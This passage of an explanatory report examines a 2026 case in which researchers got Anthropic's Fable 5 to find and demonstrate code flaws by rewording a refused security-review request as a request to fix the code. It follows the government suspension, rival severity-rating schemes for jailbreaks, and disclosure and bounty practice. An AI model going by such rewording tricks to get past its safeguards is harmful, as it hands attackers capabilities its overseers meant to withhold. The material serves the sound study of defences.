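Many readers would have taken away a broader claim. The first sentence of the announcement calls Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". The same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said the safeguards "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". Someone who read only those lines could reasonably treat any bypass as proof that the safeguards had failed.

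After the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that it had said so clearly at launch. In the launch post, Anthropic clearly stated that universal jailbreaks might exist, but it distinguished the narrower kind only in the footnote.

The false-positive figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier paper. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would be affected.

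An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users the safeguards hinder most. Security workers joked online about how little the model would do for them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### The order and the return

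Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* is the most detailed account of the next three days, though it relies heavily on unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision.

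On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

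The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an additional classifier.

### What Amazon's researchers did

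The fullest description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

According to her, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several more steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

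Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and in her view Fable 5 was doing that. It is hard to agree with her that this wasn't a bypass, because Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws, then found them when the researchers reworded the request. Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass.

Her claim that the work is useful to defenders is stronger. A script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the original flaw and confirm that nothing happens. An attacker could start from the same script. This may explain why people described the results so differently. Moussouris wrote of test scripts, while Anthropic said that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the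 concerns centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates a flaw.

### Four positions

Anthropic said the finding was minor and that withdrawing a model over it was unreasonable. It argued that nobody could release a leading model if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process based on technical facts, but said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

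**The US government** made its case mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The government had good reason to investigate quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the safeguards are most of what keeps the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities, and when someone finds a gap within two days, others are more likely. That doesn't show that this particular gap was dangerous.

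**Amazon**, which invests heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, has said little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security and that it keeps those discussions private. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important purpose of the safeguards was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said Amazon's red team had helped improve the safeguards. She didn't mention the report or say how serious Amazon had thought it was.

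Outside security experts mostly opposed the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The signatories conceded that models in the Mythos class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but said they are "not uniquely good" (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They also doubted whether the reported behaviour counted as offensive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

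These experts know the subject, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't yet read Amazon's report. Many signatories also use these models at work and wanted them back. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's best argument was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also tested eight other models on the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

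If this is right, an attacker had little reason to use Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had an obvious interest in the result, and didn't say how many tries each model needed. A model that "could" find a flaw might succeed every time or only once in 50 attempts. Amazon's researchers had also tried an Opus model, so their report may contain an independent comparison, but Moussouris doesn't give the results.

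The test was also too easy to show how much better a stronger model is, because even Haiku 4.5 could do it. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Amazon's finding would have been much more worrying if the same rewording had got Fable 5 to find unknown flaws in well-defended software, or to combine several into a working attack. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. That fairly describes what Amazon tried, but Anthropic reported no test of the technique on harder targets.

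The evidence for the main claims varied a good deal.

| Claim | Who tested it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak by launch | Bounty hunters, outside organisations and the UK institute | The testers were outsiders, but Anthropic reported their results |
| Rewording a request got past the safeguards | Amazon | Anthropic confirmed it, and Moussouris read the report |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Experts found it plausible, but none reported repeating the test |
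| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Amazon's red team worked on the safeguards but gave no figure |

FAR.AI's later ranking supports the first claim to some extent, since none of its 1,500 fixed attacks was universal against Fable 5.

Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion, and it does not describe the tests they ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributed the description to CAISI itself and called the safeguards "US-approved".

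Outsiders had even less information for judging another jailbreak claim made just after launch. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so someone could easily mistake that model's answer for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5.

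### What the 99% covers

The 99% in the invented example was the share of all harmful requests that the classifier caught. Anthropic's figure is much narrower. The company says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier works against other techniques, or against someone who knows about the fix and changes the wording again.

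Anthropic also hasn't said how many cases it tested or how much they varied. By the calculation used for FAR.AI's random attacks, confirming the figure would take about 300 attempts without a miss, on code with varied flaws. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise this behaviour, so the result is closer to that of a static test than an adaptive one.

Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That would make the misses less worrying, but the assessment is the company's own.

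Anthropic is vaguer still about how the fix affects harmless requests. It says the classifier flags them "more often during routine coding and debugging tasks", but not how much more often. If the fix raised the false-positive rate in the invented example from 1% to 1.5%, it would block about 5,000 more harmless requests in every million. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out that users had already found the first version too restrictive. A company deciding whether to buy Fable 5 for its programmers would probably care more about the size of the increase in false positives than about the 99%.

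### Judging the finding

Much of the dispute was about ordinary vulnerability research. A vulnerability researcher could look at the code and say whether the flaws were minor, whether the scripts did anything unusual and whether criminals already had tools that did the same. Moussouris and many of the people who signed the letter could answer these questions. A machine-learning researcher with no security experience might have seen a refused request succeed on the second try and assumed the safeguard had failed seriously.

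But vulnerability researchers can't tell from a handful of examples whether a classifier has one gap or hundreds. That takes someone who can vary the wording systematically, count the successes and recognise when a test is too easy to show a difference between two models. Moussouris, for example, wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocked the technique almost every time. She was right that a fix would have a downside, because it made the model worse at everyday coding.

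It was harder to decide what the classifier should block. Anthropic classes the search for security flaws as "ambiguous" because both attackers and defenders do it, and its classifiers block ambiguous requests. Yet Anthropic described the Amazon technique as minor, a category it mostly reserves for requests in the safety margin. Deciding which category such work belongs in requires knowing how attacks happen. A machine-learning engineer can then train the classifier to match that decision.

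Even a perfectly trained classifier would have difficulty telling defenders from attackers, because both can send exactly the same request about the same code. Software can distinguish them only if it has information about who they are. Anthropic's solution is to reserve Mythos 5 for vetted defenders, a form of access control that depends on how well the company checks applicants and protects their accounts.

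## Rating bypasses and deciding what to publish

In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was, and they had no common scale for measuring it. The software industry has a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 and helps companies decide what to patch first.

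In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, released a rough equivalent for jailbreaks called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Version 1.0 covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

### Four scores

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

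| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Hacking ability similar to that of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of task, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
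| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending on queries, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The Forum adds the scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Addition alone would give some odd results. For example, a public trick that lets any novice get basic hacking advice on many subjects would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, while a jailbreak that gave one expert team the full capabilities of a leading model, but only against a single target and after months of work, would score 3.

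The Forum therefore makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbreak that helps someone launch an ordinary one adds no capability, however easy it is to use. It would rate higher if it produced a better attack than the ones for sale. Developers still need to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but usage policies and ordinary security ratings should be enough.

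Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has much the same four components and five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which helps to explain why capability gain needs a special rule. Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. If one point stood for ten times the harm and another for ten times as many attackers, together they would mean a hundredfold increase in risk. But a score of 0 would only multiply the risk by one, so no sum could show that a jailbreak adds no danger at all.

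CVSS handles this the same way. Version 3.1 combines a score for the harm a flaw could do with a score for how easy it is to exploit, but the result is 0 if the flaw does no harm. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI developers have reached a conclusion that software vulnerability specialists reached years ago.

The Forum could have chosen a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an AI bug-bounty programme started by Mozilla, uses the formula

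score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of forbidden subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and F is the average quality of the forbidden answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one vendor and one model, it would score 5.05. The formula is easy to calculate, but it has no term for whether the answers give an attacker anything new.

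### The Amazon finding, scored twice

The table below applies the Forum's four scores to the Amazon finding as an illustration. It is not an official rating, and the scores of 1 and 2 are rough judgements between the two extremes.

| Score | On Anthropic's account | On the concerns attributed to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could do the same | 3: the technique opened the way to Mythos-level hacking |
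| Capability scope | 1: it worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | 2: it helped with both finding flaws and exploiting them |
| Ease of deployment | 1: skilled researchers did several steps by hand | 2: rewording the request did most of the work |
| Ease of discovery | 2: researchers found it within days | 2: researchers found it within days |
| Sum | 4 | 9 |

Anthropic's score of 0 for capability gain would keep the rating at the bottom whatever the other scores were, even if Anthropic accepted the government's view on everything else. The same finding would be rated near the top with a 3 for capability gain and a total of 9 out of 12.

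The two sides could in principle have settled this by trying the rewording on difficult flaws that weaker models usually miss, but Anthropic didn't report such a test.

According to Axios, Anthropic officials told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same result. The point about other models would help Anthropic on the Forum's scale, but simplicity raises the scores for discovery and deployment because a simple technique is easier to find and use.

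The capability scope score is also open to dispute. In its July post, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four categories. "Prohibited" uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes developing exploits, and "low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Fixing simple or known flaws counts as "benign".

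In one case, Fable 5 responded to Amazon's benign-sounding request to fix code by also writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. An official could reasonably classify that code as exploit development, which Anthropic says it aims to block. Anthropic could reply that the demonstration is hardly a weapon, because any small model can write one like it.

### Who can assign the scores

Anthropic says capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation (its name for ease of deployment) concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an attacker might need weeks of careful prompting to get past the safeguards, but then receive an attack that even a professional hacker could not have written.

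A security specialist has to judge whether the model's output is any good. If the model lists 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two, so Anthropic would lower the score for capability gain. Comparing the output with a weaker model's also takes machine-learning skill, because a tester who gives the weaker model one badly worded request may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task.

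Rating capability scope also requires both kinds of knowledge. A security specialist can judge whether two hacking tasks are unrelated, and a machine-learning tester can check whether the same technique works on both. Rating ease of deployment and ease of discovery mostly requires knowing how models respond to prompts. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak would be useful evidence for the discovery score. But security staff who monitor criminal forums are more likely to know whether a technique is already circulating.

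### A baseline that moves

Scoring capability gain requires deciding what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that found it would score 0, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

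A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay constant, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021. That makes sense for a company with an unpatched server, which is as easy to break into as ever. But a jailbreak rating measures what the model adds for attackers, which shrinks as other tools improve.

A moving baseline can still produce strange incentives. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can use it instead of jailbreaking other models. Jailbreaks of every other company's models then become less serious on the Forum's scale, even though the public is no safer. FAR.AI makes the related point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach.

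The baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of five new models, once jailbroken, makes an attacker 10% more productive than the last, the five together make the attacker about 61% more productive. Each jailbreak might still be rated only 0 or 1 for capability gain, so a government that acts only on high ratings might never act.

A capability-gain score also depends on whose existing abilities the scorer uses as the baseline. Anthropic gives its highest score to output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of novices do what experts can already do might therefore score lower. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, however, the number of people who attempt an attack counts as much as each person's chance of success.

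The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. Until developers agree on a baseline, a rating should come with its date and a list of the models and tools used for comparison, so that a reader in 2028 can tell what a rating of zero meant in 2026.

### Developers as authors

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each knows its own safeguards well but also benefits when jailbreaks of its models get low ratings. Capability gain is the easiest measure for a developer to skew in its own favor, because the developer can choose which models to compare and how much effort to put into each. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's July draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

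The members' interests sometimes differ. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, reported the Fable 5 bypass. A competitor might also challenge a rating that looks too generous. But SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's ranking, is not one of the six members, so the framework may have less influence on the companies that need it most.

Kumari says in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. A useful test would be to have outside experts rate the same jailbreaks as the developers, without seeing the developers' scores. If the two groups' scores for capability gain often differed by two or three points, the sum of the four scores would look more precise than it is.

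### From a private report to a public one

Publishing a jailbreak can make it more dangerous. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's discoverability score depends on whether a technique is already public, can be found with ordinary red-teaming, or takes specialist work to find and remains confidential. Publishing a hard-to-find technique therefore raises its rating, even though the model hasn't changed.

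Software researchers handle such situations through coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which reproduces it and writes a patch. They agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report. Customers then learn about the flaw when they can protect themselves, and the deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring the report.

This routine depends on the vendor being able to fix the flaw. A developer can train a classifier to block a reported jailbreak, but a reworded version of the attack may still get through, so publication may never become safe. In a footnote to its June post, Anthropic says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Under the company's July scale, staff can raise a rating when no fix is likely soon.

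When a developer improves the safeguards on a model it hosts, every customer gets the improvement at once, which is an advantage over most software. But if the model's weights have been published, the developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

A jailbreak can also affect models from several companies, since many techniques exploit the general tendency of language models to follow instructions. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. The Frontier Model Forum has a system for its members to share information about threats. That helps with the largest American developers, but a researcher would still have to contact other developers separately.

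Even reproducing a jailbreak can be difficult. Kumari notes that a prompt that fails once may work if changed or repeated. If a technique works 5% of the time, a developer that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing only failures, and would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A good report should therefore state the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version and settings.

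### Bounties for bypasses

In *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute cautiously supported public programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses. They think these programmes can help keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage responsible disclosure.

But the two bodies advise developers to have sound basic security, finish their internal reviews and fix obvious weaknesses before opening a programme. Developers should also tell participants exactly what counts as a bypass and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Both bodies warn that sorting through the reports takes considerable effort.

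Models respond randomly, so staff have to test each technique repeatedly, which adds to that effort. If a programme receives 300 reports and staff try each technique 59 times, they will have 17,700 results to grade before they fix anything. Software can do much of the grading, but somebody still has to check it for mistakes. A company that opens a programme too early may spend most of its time on reports of weaknesses it could have found itself.

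When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says the programme allows coordinated publication and doesn't pay researchers or make them sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

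The difference is understandable, because security researchers are used to publishing their work and defenders can learn from an account of a hacking jailbreak, while few members of the public could protect themselves better after reading how to get instructions for a nerve agent. But the hacking programme doesn't pay, so the chance to publish is one of the main rewards it can offer. That may not be enough to attract experts for the days of work that breaking a strong safeguard can take. By contrast, a bounty programme that Anthropic opened in May 2025 offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

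Anthropic also plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. When it confirms a jailbreak of the most serious kind, such as one that attackers are using to damage power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately.

Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them. These commitments might prevent a repeat of some of June's confusion, but they don't cover what the government or other companies tell Anthropic.

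### Publishing the defence

Developers must also decide how much to reveal about their safeguards. The main argument for publishing everything is that others can then test the safeguards and copy those that work. Nasr and colleagues could retest twelve defences only because they could run or rebuild them. If FAR.AI is right that security depends on the weakest models, a company that publishes a good defence may also help people who never use its products.

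FAR.AI's minimum standard would have been hard to write if every company had kept its methods secret. Anthropic has described how its newest classifiers use numbers inside the model, and Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that also monitor a model's internal signals. Published methods make it possible to compare the two approaches, though the similarity doesn't show that one company copied the other.

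Attackers can read the same publications. Nasr and colleagues' search attack was more successful against the MELON defence when it used full details of the defence, and the UK institute's testers had inside information when they found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support keeping some details private. But MELON failed most of the time even against attackers who knew nothing about it, and a defence that depends entirely on secrecy will fail when someone guesses or leaks the secret.

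Some details help attackers much more than others. A description of how a classifier works gives other developers most of what they need to build one. A copy of the classifier lets attackers test thousands of prompts on their own computer, without paying for queries or risking an account ban. Attackers can use a published list of forbidden requests to learn roughly what the model will refuse, but the list also helps honest users understand why the model refused them. Anthropic accepted that trade-off when it published its four categories of hacking request.

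A developer can also publish its claims and results while sharing the sensitive details only with vetted testers. Those testers might receive the classifier's scores, the exact policy and any jailbreaks that still work. Anthropic has promised selected government bodies early access to some new models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the government's testers.

Independent testers also have to decide what to publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each model's results and describes the methods, but withholds the test questions to keep them out of training data. In November 2026 it reported a 5.7% chance that Google's Gemini 4 Neon would fail within one attempt on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse. Readers can compare that result with those of dozens of other models, but they can't check whether the questions were good.

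With vetted testers, the public has to trust both the testers and whoever chose them. A developer could pick friendly testers or stop inviting those who find embarrassing problems. The results would be more convincing if an outside body chose the testers and the developer agreed in advance to publish the testers' overall conclusion, even when the details have to stay private.

### What the law requires

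The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework, report on each such model to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate it. The underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

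The code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. METR (2025) has published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter of the code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and release a report with each new leading model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require an outside audit. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

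A jailbreak that hasn't caused harm often falls outside these reporting duties. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires actual harm, so the Amazon finding probably wouldn't have qualified. Both the EU code and the California law also let developers withhold sensitive security details from what they publish.

These rules depend heavily on what companies write in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. It assesses twelve of them against 65 criteria to find out what each company had promised. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a regulator will struggle to show that the company broke its promise. A promise to withstand a stated attacker for a stated number of hours would be much easier to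 check.
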